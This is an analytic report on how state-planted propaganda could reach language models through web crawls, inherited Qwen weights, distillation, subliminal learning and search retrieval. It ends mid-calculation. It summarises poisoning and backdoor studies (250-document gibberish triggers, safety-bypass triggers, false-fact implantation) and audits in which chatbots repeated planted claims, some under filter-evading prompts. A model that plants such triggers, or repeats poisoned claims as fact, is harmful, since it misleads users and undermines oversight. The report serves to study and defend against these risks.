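The archives hold much more text from state outlets that publish under their own names. Li and colleagues measured this with WorldStateMedia, a dataset they extracted from FineWeb, which is a version of Common Crawl filtered and deduplicated for training language models. They found the web addresses of the state-run and public media listed in the State Media Monitor database and pulled every matching page from FineWeb, which produced 118 million articles from 136 countries. These pages are a step closer to a model's training data than the ones DFRLab counted, because they have already passed one round of filtering.

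State media made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Over the same period, the proportion of those pages that came from outlets under government editorial control, such as RT, rose from 39% to 93%. The rest came from editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. It would be easy to read this as a flood of propaganda, but multiplying the figures gives a calmer picture:

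2013: 0.36% × 39% ≈ 0.14% of English pages

2025: 0.19% × 93% ≈ 0.18% of English pages

Controlled media's share of the English web has grown only modestly. The sharp change came after mid-2024, when independent broadcasters began to block crawlers and their archived pages fell several-fold. Labelling also has some effect, because Li and colleagues apply the database's 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 the database reclassified USAGM's outlets, including Voice of America, as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled proportion rises from 33% to 82%.

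Russia's state outlets account for 8.26 million of the English pages, second only to the 15.7 million from the United States and more than three times China's 2.35 million. That is about 200 times the number of archived pages from the English Pravda site. The comparison is rough because the state media pages accumulated over twelve years, but a fairer count would still leave a wide gap. RT's English articles are planted text, since the Russian government publishes them to influence foreigners. Most of the English text planted by Russia that researchers have counted was therefore published openly, and much of what the Pravda network adds is copied from it.

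The shares are higher in the languages that matter most for blowback. State media of all countries supply 1.0% of pages in Russian and 7.8% of those in Belarusian. Controlled outlets account for only 59.9% of the Belarusian-language state media pages, or 4.7% of all pages in Belarusian. The controlled category includes the American-funded Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty as well as the Minsk government's media. Belarus's state outlets also have 852,000 pages in languages other than English, many of them presumably in Russian.

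Most of this text is not planted, because Russian state media write in Russian mainly for Russians. It would be in the training data even if Russia had never tried to influence anyone abroad, so it raises p₀, the rate at which a home model would repeat the state's claims anyway, and can't be counted as blowback.

Li and colleagues identified state media by web address, which misses copies on other sites. RT, for instance, runs a mirror under a different domain name that DFRLab could still open from within the EU. Waight and colleagues avoided this problem in the first of their six studies by searching for the text itself. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that they could trace to scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They looked for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles in the Chinese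 part of CulturaX, a training dataset derived largely from Common Crawl. The overlaps were long enough that human checkers generally suspected that one document had been copied from the other or both from a common source.

They found 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, which is 16 times the number of documents from Baidu, the Chinese company whose sites include an online encyclopaedia. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news domains. A search by address would therefore have found about

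1.64% × 12% ≈ 0.2%

of the documents. Li and colleagues' figure for Chinese state media, which does come from a search by address, is also 0.2%. The agreement is partly luck, since the two teams used different datasets and different lists of sites. But it gives an idea of how much a list of addresses can miss, and the Russian figure of 1.0% is probably too low for the same reason.

| Text counted | Found by | Compared with | Share |
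|---|---|---|---|
| English Pravda site, to November 2025 (DFRLab) | Address | One unfiltered monthly crawl, all languages | 0.002% |
| State media in English, 2025 (Li and colleagues) | Address | Filtered English pages | 0.19% |
| State media in Russian, 2013–2024 (Li and colleagues) | Address | Filtered Russian pages | 1.0% |
| State media in Belarusian, 2013–2024 (Li and colleagues) | Address | Filtered Belarusian pages | 7.8% |
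| Chinese state-coordinated text (Waight and colleagues) | Shared wording | Chinese documents in CulturaX | 1.64% |

### Why the share of a topic matters more

The denominators of these figures differ too much to conclude that Belarusian state media are 3,900 times as influential as the Pravda site. An unfiltered crawl includes shop listings, error pages and spam in every language, and removing them raises the share of everything else. The Belarusian percentage is high largely because the Belarusian-language web is small. Russian state outlets publish far more, but they make up a smaller share of the much larger Russian-language web.

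Planted text's share of the whole web is also a poor guide to what a model learns about a particular subject. A model's information about a Ukrainian general, for example, comes mostly from documents that mention the general. If a crawl of 2 billion pages contains 200 pages about a minor event and 150 of them are planted, the planted pages are 0.0000075% of the crawl but 75% of its pages on the event.

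In Waight and colleagues' Chinese data, the matched share on political subjects ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. The invented call between Zelenskyy and the Belgian prime minister is more extreme, because almost every early page about it came from Radio Prima or sites that copied it. Nobody has published a similar breakdown by topic for the archived Pravda pages. DFRLab cites a Ukrainian government centre's estimate that Russian influence channels produce 63% of foreign content about Ukraine, but that figure seems very high and comes from a party to the war.

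Even a good count by topic would cover only what is in the archive, not how much of that text a developer kept. Repeated captures can also inflate the count. WorldStateMedia has 118 million articles, but only 58 million remain after deduplication across the whole collection. The count also can't be used to predict what a chatbot will cite when it searches the web. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the frequent use of hostile-state sources in Russian answers mainly to how AI assistants retrieve pages, since the use of those sources did not increase before the Latvian election.

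The most useful number for assessing blowback onto Russian models would be the count of archived pages from the network's Russian-language sites. DFRLab's figures cover only the English-language site, but anyone could repeat the search for the other sites because Common Crawl's index is public.

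## How planted text could enter Russian and allied models

Sber, the state-controlled bank that makes GigaChat, trained the chatbot's models on Common Crawl, the archive where DFRLab found planted pages. This is the strongest evidence that text planted for foreigners could reach a Russian model. Other Russian developers disclose less about their data, and Chinese laboratories disclose very little. Several Russian developers have built on the weights of Chinese models or trained on their answers, so planted text could reach their models even if the developers never collected it themselves.

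### What Russian developers disclose

Sber's GigaChat team gives the fullest account of its training data in *GigaChat Family* (2025). The team took Common Crawl's 2017 to 2023 releases, kept pages in six languages, and used language models and other classifiers to select educational or otherwise informative text. That left 4.4 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Books and academic papers supplied another 630 billion tokens, and code supplied 230 billion. The team also used Wikipedia, which cites the Pravda network.

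English made up 63.76% of the web text and Russian 26.49%:

4.4 trillion × 63.76% ≈ 2.8 trillion English tokens

4.4 trillion × 26.49% ≈ 1.2 trillion Russian tokens

This version of GigaChat therefore drew on more than twice as much English web text as Russian. That weakens the redundancy view, which assumes that most of the training text is state-controlled. Propaganda written in English for Americans and Europeans is also in the part of the web that Sber used most. Russian companies may have little choice but to use foreign-language text. According to UNN's *CPD*, a news item based on a statement from a Ukrainian government centre, the oil company Rosneft told Russia's digital ministry that there was too little Russian-language data to develop national models in isolation. The centre is hardly neutral, but Sber's own figures are consistent with its account.

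Common Crawl saved the RT article about Ukrainian laboratories and the RRN pages in 2023, so Sber's starting material probably included them. The archived pages from the English Pravda site are almost all too recent to have been included. A classifier that selects educational text would probably reject a lot of news, true or false, and Sber has not published what remained after filtering. Sber removed exact duplicates in every language but looked for near-duplicates only in English, which gave lightly edited copies of a Russian article a better chance of staying in the data.

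Sber discloses less about its newer models. The description published with *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* names no web source but lists about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic (model-written) text, compared with 9 billion in the earlier paper. Some of the new material consists of questions and answers that a model generated from existing documents. Sber's own processing could therefore hide the origin of a planted claim, because the question and answer no longer carry the address of the original page. For *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the 2026 flagship, Sber's description doesn't mention training data. A Telegram announcement, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra Publicly Released*, mentions "our own LLM-filtered Common Crawl", so Sber evidently still uses that archive.

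Yandex owns Russia's largest search engine and presumably trains on its own crawl, which outsiders can't search as they can Common Crawl. PromptLayer, which makes software for managing prompts, lists 15 trillion tokens for the main training phase of YandexGPT 5 Lite, 60% of them from web pages. That would be about 9 trillion web tokens, twice Sber's total, but PromptLayer doesn't list the sites they came from.

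No Belarusian developer appears to have published anything comparable. State media's large share of Belarusian-language pages may matter less than it seems, since Belarusian was not among the six languages Sber kept. But those state outlets probably also publish a good deal in Russian, which Sber kept. Belarusians who use a Russian chatbot depend on its developer's choices.

### What Chinese laboratories disclose

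Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives the company credit for disclosing that total and the models that wrote its synthetic text, but none for explaining how it crawls the web or which public datasets it uses. Alibaba also appears to have a licensing deal with China Media Group, the state broadcaster that runs CGTN. Such a deal would put official text directly into the training data and raise the baseline p₀ for Beijing's claims, though not necessarily for Moscow's.

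DeepSeek expanded its previous model's data into a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The paper names no web sources for the corpus, but it describes a filter that removes mass-produced and templated pages to prevent model collapse, a loss of quality that can occur when models train on other models' output. This filter might catch the Pravda sites, but it would presumably leave the TASS and RT originals in place. For the images and accompanying text in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek preferred cleaning raw web material to rewriting it with a model, so less of that text becomes hard to trace to its source.

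### Inherited weights

T-Bank, a large Russian online bank, builds its T-pro models on Qwen. T-Tech's *T-pro-it-1.0*, from the bank's technology arm, started from Qwen 2.5. T-Tech then trained it on 100 billion tokens that included Russian pages from Common Crawl, so this model had two chances to absorb planted text. For *T-pro 2.0* (2025) the developers started from Qwen3-32B and added an intermediate training stage of 40 billion tokens:

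40 billion ÷ 36 trillion ≈ 0.1%

Alibaba chose nearly all the text that T-Tech's Russian model, T-pro 2.0, learned from before its final training. It labels most of its training text for qualities such as educational value and safety, and uses the labels to help filter it. If Alibaba happened to discard the Pravda sites as spam, T-pro 2.0 benefits, but if Alibaba kept them, T-Tech can't remove them.

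Yandex did something similar with a much larger model, initialising Alice AI LLM, introduced in October 2025, with the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. According to LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, it then ran full pretraining on its own data. That should have diluted whatever the Qwen weights contained, by an unknown amount. An expert quoted by the AI Alliance, a Russian industry association that includes Yandex, said its companies had built their models independently of external suppliers "from the very beginning", which is difficult to reconcile with Yandex's use of the Qwen weights.

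The independence claim is easier to accept for a newer model, Alice AI Foundation LLM, which Yandex released in September 2026. The model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, and a spokesperson said it contained no foreign third-party components, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026). A law that took effect that month reserves "sovereign" status for models trained entirely inside Russia, as Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* explains, so Yandex had a reason to stop using Qwen.

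Sber's developers state in *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* that they trained those models "without relying on foreign base weights". Dubow (2025), in *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language*, wrote that DeepSeek's code formed the basis of GigaChat MAX. The GigaChat team acknowledges taking design ideas from DeepSeek, but a design, unlike weights, carries no training text.

Smaller Russian projects often can't afford to train a model from scratch, so some adapt foreign ones. *Borealis* (Ilya, Ksenia and colleagues, 2026) combines a small Qwen model with OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper to understand spoken Russian and English. Another team adapted a model from the French company Mistral.

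Many Russian businesses use foreign models directly instead of going through a Russian developer. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's models processed only 54% of the tokens on Yandex's own cloud platform in the first half of the year, while Qwen processed 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 7.5%. The Chinese share was more than a third, and some of Yandex's 54% may have come from Alice AI LLM, which has Qwen origins. GPT-OSS is the simplest case, since the effects of any text planted to influence this American model would also reach its Russian users.

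### Distillation

A planted claim can pass from a teacher model, which writes answers, to a student model, which trains on them, only if someone asks the teacher a question that brings up the claim, the teacher repeats it, and the developer keeps that answer in the training data.

*T-pro 2.0* is the best-documented example in Russia. Its developers used Qwen3-235B to rewrite every answer in the intermediate training stage. For the next stage, they collected about 468,000 instructions and generated eight candidate answers to each with Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3. They then used a reward model, which scores answers for quality, to guide their selection. T-Tech had built it from Qwen3-32B, so a Chinese-derived model also helped judge the Chinese models' answers.

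Suppose that a teacher repeats a planted claim in 5% of its answers to relevant questions, the rate that *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found for Western chatbots. If the eight answers are independent, the chance that at least one contains the claim is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%.

The reward model could still reject a teacher's answer that repeats a planted claim. A bigger obstacle is that the training instructions have to include a question about the claim's subject. T-Tech's instructions cover maths, code, science, writing and general knowledge, and probably very few concern a minor event in Ukraine. T-Tech also found that leaving raw web text out of the intermediate stage raised the model's score on a Russian version of a maths competition from 0.60 to 0.67. If other developers find the same, planted pages will have fewer direct ways into the later stages of training, and the teacher's answers will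 matter more.

T-Tech's teacher models were Chinese. Text planted in the West can return to Russia or China by this route only if a developer there trains on a Western model's answers. Saiga, an early family of Russian chatbots, was openly trained on Russian conversations generated by ChatGPT. The evidence about Chinese laboratories is more contentious. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both accusers compete with these companies, and outsiders can't inspect the account records. Even if the accusations are correct, Kremlin claims would seldom come up in the exchanges with Claude, because Anthropic described the targets as mainly reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.

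Distillation can also happen by accident. In material accompanying its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages it had trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As people publish more chatbot output, any web crawl will pick up more of it.

Training on the outputs of another company's model is now so common that Microsoft AI (2026) advertises having trained its MAI-Thinking-1 "without distillation from third-party models". Developers often check the answers of this "teacher" model only superficially. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), for example, used DeepSeek-V3.2 as a teacher and discarded answers that revealed the teacher's identity or contained Chinese characters, but these two filters would not remove a false claim written in English.

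### Subliminal learning

A student model can also pick up a trait that never appears in the teacher's text. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues called this "subliminal learning" in July 2025. In one experiment, they gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the purely numerical outputs and trained a second copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, this student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% before the training. Other students acquired a general tendency to give harmful answers, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

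The effect depended on the two models starting from the same weights, or nearly the same. It largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different families. The authors also proved a simplified version mathematically. Let Δt be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, J the matrix that describes how the shared starting model's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and η the size of the student's training step. One step of imitating the teacher changes the student's weights by approximately

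Δs ≈ η JᵀJ Δt, so Δs · Δt ≈ η‖JΔt‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the training text is about. If the two models start from different weights, J differs between them and the argument fails.

T-pro 2.0 doesn't clearly meet this condition, because its main teacher and its base model are Qwen3 models of different sizes. Alice AI LLM would come closer if Yandex had trained it on answers from Qwen3-235B, but nothing suggests it did. The experiments also transmitted preferences and dispositions, which are different from a belief about a particular event. Ordinary distillation, in which the teacher states the claim, works between any two models and is a more plausible route for planted text.

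### What anyone has traced

The archive route is the best documented, because Sber and T-Tech confirm that they used Common Crawl and DFRLab has counted planted pages in it. Inherited weights come second, because the Russian developers disclosed that they started from Qwen, but Alibaba hasn't published enough to estimate how much planted text Qwen absorbed. Distillation from Chinese models into Russian ones is equally certain, while the evidence for distillation from Western models is less complete. Nobody has shown that a student model picked up a planted claim from a teacher model's answers. Subliminal learning has no known connection to propaganda. Search is easier to check than any of these, since a chatbot that searches usually lists its sources.

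No published study appears to have followed a planted text along any of these routes into a Russian, Belarusian or Chinese model. Researchers now have the access to try, because Sber has published the base version of GigaChat 3.5 and copies of its weights saved during training. Anyone with enough computing power could prompt the model with the opening sentence of the RT article, as DFRLab did with Llama, and the saved copies might show when it learned the text. A story that Russian media never carried would make a better test.

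## How much text it takes to change a model's answers

Text planted in a model's training data can have several effects, which people often confuse. It can create a hidden trigger, a string of characters that changes the model's behaviour whenever it appears in a question. The model can memorise the text and recite it. The text can also change the facts or tone of the model's ordinary answers. Propagandists mostly want this last effect, but the most quoted number in this debate, 250 documents, comes from an experiment on triggers.

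### Hidden triggers

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on ordinary text mixed with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The poisoned documents were designed to teach a model to produce gibberish after a particular string of characters and to behave normally otherwise. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach this behavior, but 100 were not.

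The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest models' training text was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The largest models in the study trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them from poisoning. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data in tests where a trigger made a model switch from English to German or made a finished chatbot comply with harmful requests.

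DFRLab cites the study as showing that 250 documents can compromise the answers of very large models. But the study doesn't show that 250 articles would implant a political claim, mainly because its trigger appeared nowhere else in the training data. However much clean text the team added, none of it contradicted what the model learned about the trigger from the poisoned documents. A false claim about the war in Ukraine, however, has to compete with a huge number of other documents about the war.

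Gibberish is also very simple to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents. A trigger affects only the users who type it, but a propagandist wants to influence people who ask ordinary questions in their own words. A model with 13 billion parameters is also not very large. The Llama model that DFRLab tested has 405 billion.

The study may apply better to people and events that a propagandist has invented. Like a trigger, a made-up name appears in no honest document, so a fairly small number of articles might determine what a model says about it. Souly and colleagues did not test this.

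### Memorisation

DFRLab's tests on Llama 3.1 405B Base suggest that repetition matters more than volume for memorisation. The model could reproduce an RT article that Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times, but nothing from the nearly 10,000 archived pages of RRN. Most of RRN's articles may have been in the archive only once or twice. But the comparison depends on a single RT article, and other sites may have repeated its wording.

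Llama could also supply the phone numbers and web addresses of public relations firms linked to Glassbridge. Reciting a phone number doesn't show that a model has been persuaded, and reciting an RT article doesn't reliably show it either.

In the second of their six studies, Waight and colleagues tested commercial models for memorised text, because outsiders can't search those models' training data. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases especially distinctive of Chinese state-coordinated media and gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the general Chinese web.

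The official slogans were harder to guess than the ordinary phrases. When the team looked up the openings in a large body of Chinese web text, 44% of the ordinary ones had only one continuation, compared with about 6% of the official ones. The models had therefore very probably trained on the official text. But the rates of 3% to 10% can't be read as the share of Chinese state media that the models had memorised, because the team deliberately chose phrases that a model was likely to have memorised.

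The team has since repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page that accompanies the paper, newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. Changes to the test may account for part of the increase. The team told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write answers four times as long. The scoring now accepts a match anywhere in the answer. The team rescored the older models in the same way, but their shorter answers gave fewer chances of a match. The extra length probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since a long answer seldom contains the right ten words by accident.

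### Changing the tone of answers

The best evidence that state media can change ordinary answers comes from the third study by Waight and colleagues. They started with Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on very little Chinese text, and gave three copies of it additional pretraining on different Chinese documents:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- articles from state-controlled newspapers that the government had not scripted, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
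- general web pages, without any that closely resembled state-coordinated text

The team trained each copy on 64,000 documents and saved a version after every 6,400. They then gave the original model and all the saved versions the same short training in following instructions, almost entirely in English.

Each version of the model answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether that version's answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. If the extra training had made no difference, the new version's answer would have been chosen about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it was chosen almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

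Some of the changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country, while the version trained on general web pages still answered that it is an autocracy.

The 80% figure is the share of comparisons in which the retrained model gave the more favourable answer, not how often it praised the government, and a slight difference in wording can decide a comparison. When GPT-4o rated each answer separately, the scripted articles still had the largest effect. The team also got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

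The same 6,400 articles would probably do much less if they were scattered through a full training corpus. In the experiment, every document in the added stage was scripted news. In CulturaX, by contrast, state-coordinated text makes up only 1.64% of the Chinese documents:

100% ÷ 1.64% ≈ 61

The experimental dose was therefore about 61 times as concentrated. The articles also came at the end of training, which gave them more influence than they would have had in the middle, because training on new text partly overwrites what a model learned from older text (catastrophic forgetting). Llama 2 had also trained on little Chinese text, so it had learned little in Chinese that contradicted the articles. A model from a Chinese company would start with far more Chinese text.

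Waight and colleagues accept these limits and present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. But CulturaX contains 3.1 million matches to state-coordinated text, nearly 500 times the 6,400 articles, so even a much weaker effect per document could add up.

### Implanting a specific claim

Making a model friendlier to a government is different from making it repeat a particular falsehood. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted false claims during pretraining without a trigger. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which promoted one side of 100 comparisons, half between products and half factual. After chatbot training, the 7-billion-parameter model still generated a reply stating that Texas is smaller than California.

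If the team divided the planted text evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens:

100 billion × 0.1% = 100 million tokens

100 million ÷ 100 comparisons = 1 million tokens

That is equivalent to about 1,000 articles of 1,000 tokens. If the number of documents is what matters, as it was for triggers, a similar amount might be enough for a much larger model. If the share is what matters, the dose has to grow with the corpus. The web text that Sber kept for GigaChat came to 4.4 trillion tokens, so the equivalent there would be

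4.4 trillion × 0.001% = 44 million tokens,

or about 44,000 articles on a single claim. That is more than the 40,000 pages on all subjects that DFRLab found in the archive from the English Pravda site.

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results can't show which rule applies. Both estimates are probably too low for propaganda, because the planted text, unlike news articles, closely resembled the team's test questions.

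More recent experiments add a false claim to a model that has already been trained. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested 24 false claims. For each claim, they used a language model to write documents that treated it as true, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They call the results "beliefs", meaning claims that a model applies in related tasks, keeps asserting when challenged and represents internally much as it represents true statements.

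Most of the implanted claims passed these tests fairly well. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. Besides asking about the temperature, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The models usually applied the implanted claims in tasks like these and tended to stick to them through four rounds of argument with another model.

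Models abandoned claims that contradict basic knowledge much more easily. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

Claims about events that happened after the model's original training data ended were at the other extreme. Slocum and colleagues built a classifier that used the model's internal activity to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, and it failed for every claim of this kind. Planted news has the same advantage of recency. When the Pravda network published its story about Zelenskyy's phone call to the Belgian prime minister, no existing model had learned anything that contradicted it. However, even before the extra training, Llama often favoured the false versions of recent events,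 because the true events had been so surprising. The extra training therefore explains less of the result for these claims.

Documents about a single claim also made up half of the final stage of training, and no later training followed that might have weakened their effect. Other researchers have used fewer documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes 25 models that were each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They withstood objections better than a model trained to accept any facts in its prompt. This suggests that it is harder to argue a model out of a claim it learned in training than out of one in its prompt, such as a claim from a search result.

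A model's changed answers may not reflect belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained on such documents may be playing a role, or may assert a claim in one context and not in another, as the gravity example shows. A false answer misinforms the reader either way, but if answers vary with role or context, it is harder to predict from a few test questions how often the model will make the claim.

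None of these experiments shows whether labelling a text as false stops a model from learning the claim in it. This matters because fact-checkers have to repeat a claim to reject it, and a developer might prefer to label planted text instead of deleting it. After training, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, but this reduced its agreement with the implanted claims only slightly. A label in the training text might work better, since the model would learn the claim and the denial together, but that is a guess.

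### Why the share of a topic matters

The trigger result is less surprising if one counts only the documents that mention the trigger. The 250 poisoned documents were a tiny part of the corpus but all of the text about that string of characters. A high share isn't enough, though, because the attack failed with 100 documents, which were also all of the text about the trigger. Planted text probably needs both a minimum quantity and a large share of what the model learns about the subject.

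There is some evidence of a similar pattern for political opinions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and classified the documents' positions on eight issues, such as migration and social welfare. For each issue they calculated

balance = (S − O) ÷ (S + O),

where S is the number of documents in favour of a policy and O the number against. A balance of 1 means that every document with a position is in favour, and documents on other subjects don't count at all. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents had a clear political leaning. Yet the balance correlated strongly with the positions that the models took on statements from European voting guides (r = 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match).

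A correlation over eight issues can't prove that the documents caused the positions, and broad opinions about welfare may not behave like claims about a particular event. But the formula is a convenient way to see what planted text could do. Suppose a state plants 1,000 articles in favour of a claim:

| Existing documents on the subject | Balance before | Balance after |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 for, 50,000 against | 0 | 0.01 |
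| 100 for, 100 against | 0 | 0.83 |
| 90,000 for, 10,000 against | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The articles barely change a model's answers about a large, evenly divided debate, but they strongly shape its answers about a small one, which is why data voids are so useful to propagandists. They also have almost no effect where most of the text already agrees with them, as the redundancy view implies.

The calculation gives every document equal weight, which is only roughly accurate. A model learns more from text it trains on late or repeatedly, and a developer's filters may remove more of one side's documents than the other's.

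### Whether later training removes the effect

After Zhang and colleagues put their models through two common kinds of post-training, the false comparisons still had a measurable effect. So did a trigger that made the models produce gibberish, even when the poisoned text was only 0.001% of the data. But a trigger meant to make the models ignore their safety training no longer worked.

By contrast, the larger models of Graf and colleagues lost most of their planted preference. This may be because Graf and colleagues planted much less text. Zhang and colleagues' planted text also closely resembled the test questions, which may also have contributed to the difference.

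More pretraining on clean text can also weaken what a model has learned from poisoned text. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the model that switched into German, the trigger gradually became less reliable. How quickly this happened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents. They didn't test whether their triggers survive realistic post-training.

The language used in post-training also seems to matter. When Waight and colleagues translated their English instruction data into Chinese and repeated the third study, the scripted articles still made the Chinese answers more favourable to the government, but by less than before. A Chinese company would naturally do much of its post-training in Chinese, which is another reason to expect a smaller effect in practice than in the original experiment.

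Later training may do little to change a model's broad political positions. Ceron and colleagues followed one model, OLMo 3, through several stages of training and found that the correlation between its political positions and its pretraining data persisted in the finished chatbot. They could not fully separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, because both sets of data leaned the same way politically.

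All of this later training was general. A developer who knew about a planted claim could train a model to reject it, which would presumably work better, at least for questions similar to the training examples.

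## Chatbots that search the web

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a planted claim within days after it is published, without any new training. To answer a question, the model writes one or more search queries, and a search engine looks them up in its index, a stored record of the pages its crawler has visited. The engine ranks the matching pages, the chatbot's software puts text from the highest-ranked ones into the prompt, and the model uses that text to write an answer, usually with links. To reach the prompt, a planted page only has to be in the index and rank near the top.

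In February 2025, for example, the Pravda network claimed that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. Storm-1516, another Russian influence operation, had staged the video behind the story. One of the network's articles about it was dated 20 February, and when NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots on 6 March, four had repeated the claim as fact and cited the network. The story probably took no more than two weeks to reach their answers.

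The effect can also end quickly. Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, so once a page drops out of the search results, the model retains nothing from it.

### Data voids

A search engine ranks whatever pages it has, even if they are all bad, so a planted article about someone who doesn't exist can easily come top. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a fictitious Danish F-16 pilot. Russian state media reported that he had died in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on 17 January 2025. At first, a search for his name could have found little except pages that repeated the story. This lack of other sources lasts until someone publishes a denial, and many planted stories are too minor for anyone to deny.

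Chatbots may also be unable to read good reporting that does exist. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, points out that the leading newspapers in democracies usually charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey are free. A chatbot can therefore find almost no good reporting on a subject that newspapers have covered thoroughly.

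### Audits of false claims

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Each claim was presented as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation, for a total of 450 responses. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no useful answer in the rest. Fifty-six responses (12%) linked to one of the network's false stories.

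*LLMs grooming or data voids?* objects that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, used prompts meant to evade safety filters, and confused repeating a claim with flagging it. The last two objections have some merit, because a third of the prompts were deliberately hostile and NewsGuard's scoring counts an answer as misinformation even if it urges caution. But the hostile prompts evidently don't account for nearly all of the failures, since four chatbots in ten got the plain question about the effigy wrong. The totals alone couldn't rule that out, because there were 150 hostile prompts and about 151 bad answers.

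The critics ran their own test on 22 April 2025. They put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon-run biological laboratories in Armenia. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. Even if all 21 had been answers to NewsGuard's questions, the rate for those questions would have been

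21 ÷ 160 ≈ 13%,

well below NewsGuard's 33%. The softer wording probably explains part of the difference. NewsGuard's report had also been online for almost seven weeks, so a chatbot that searched for these claims could by then have found a rebuttal.

Pravda links appeared in 34 answers, all to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the network because they find nothing better, and that grooming would have produced links across all kinds of question. This is good evidence about when the links appear, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, since filling a void can itself be manipulation. The researchers accept that a campaign could target voids but doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

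Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to the Pravda network, and Grok gave the other six. Gemini never linked to the network, but it gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. It may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or guessed. Counting citations can therefore miss many of the answers that support false claims.

GDI, which looked for voids deliberately, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%. These figures include answers that repeated a claim in order to dispute it. Of the answers that repeated one, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, so the share of all answers that misled the reader outright was

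Claude: 70% × 28% ≈ 20%

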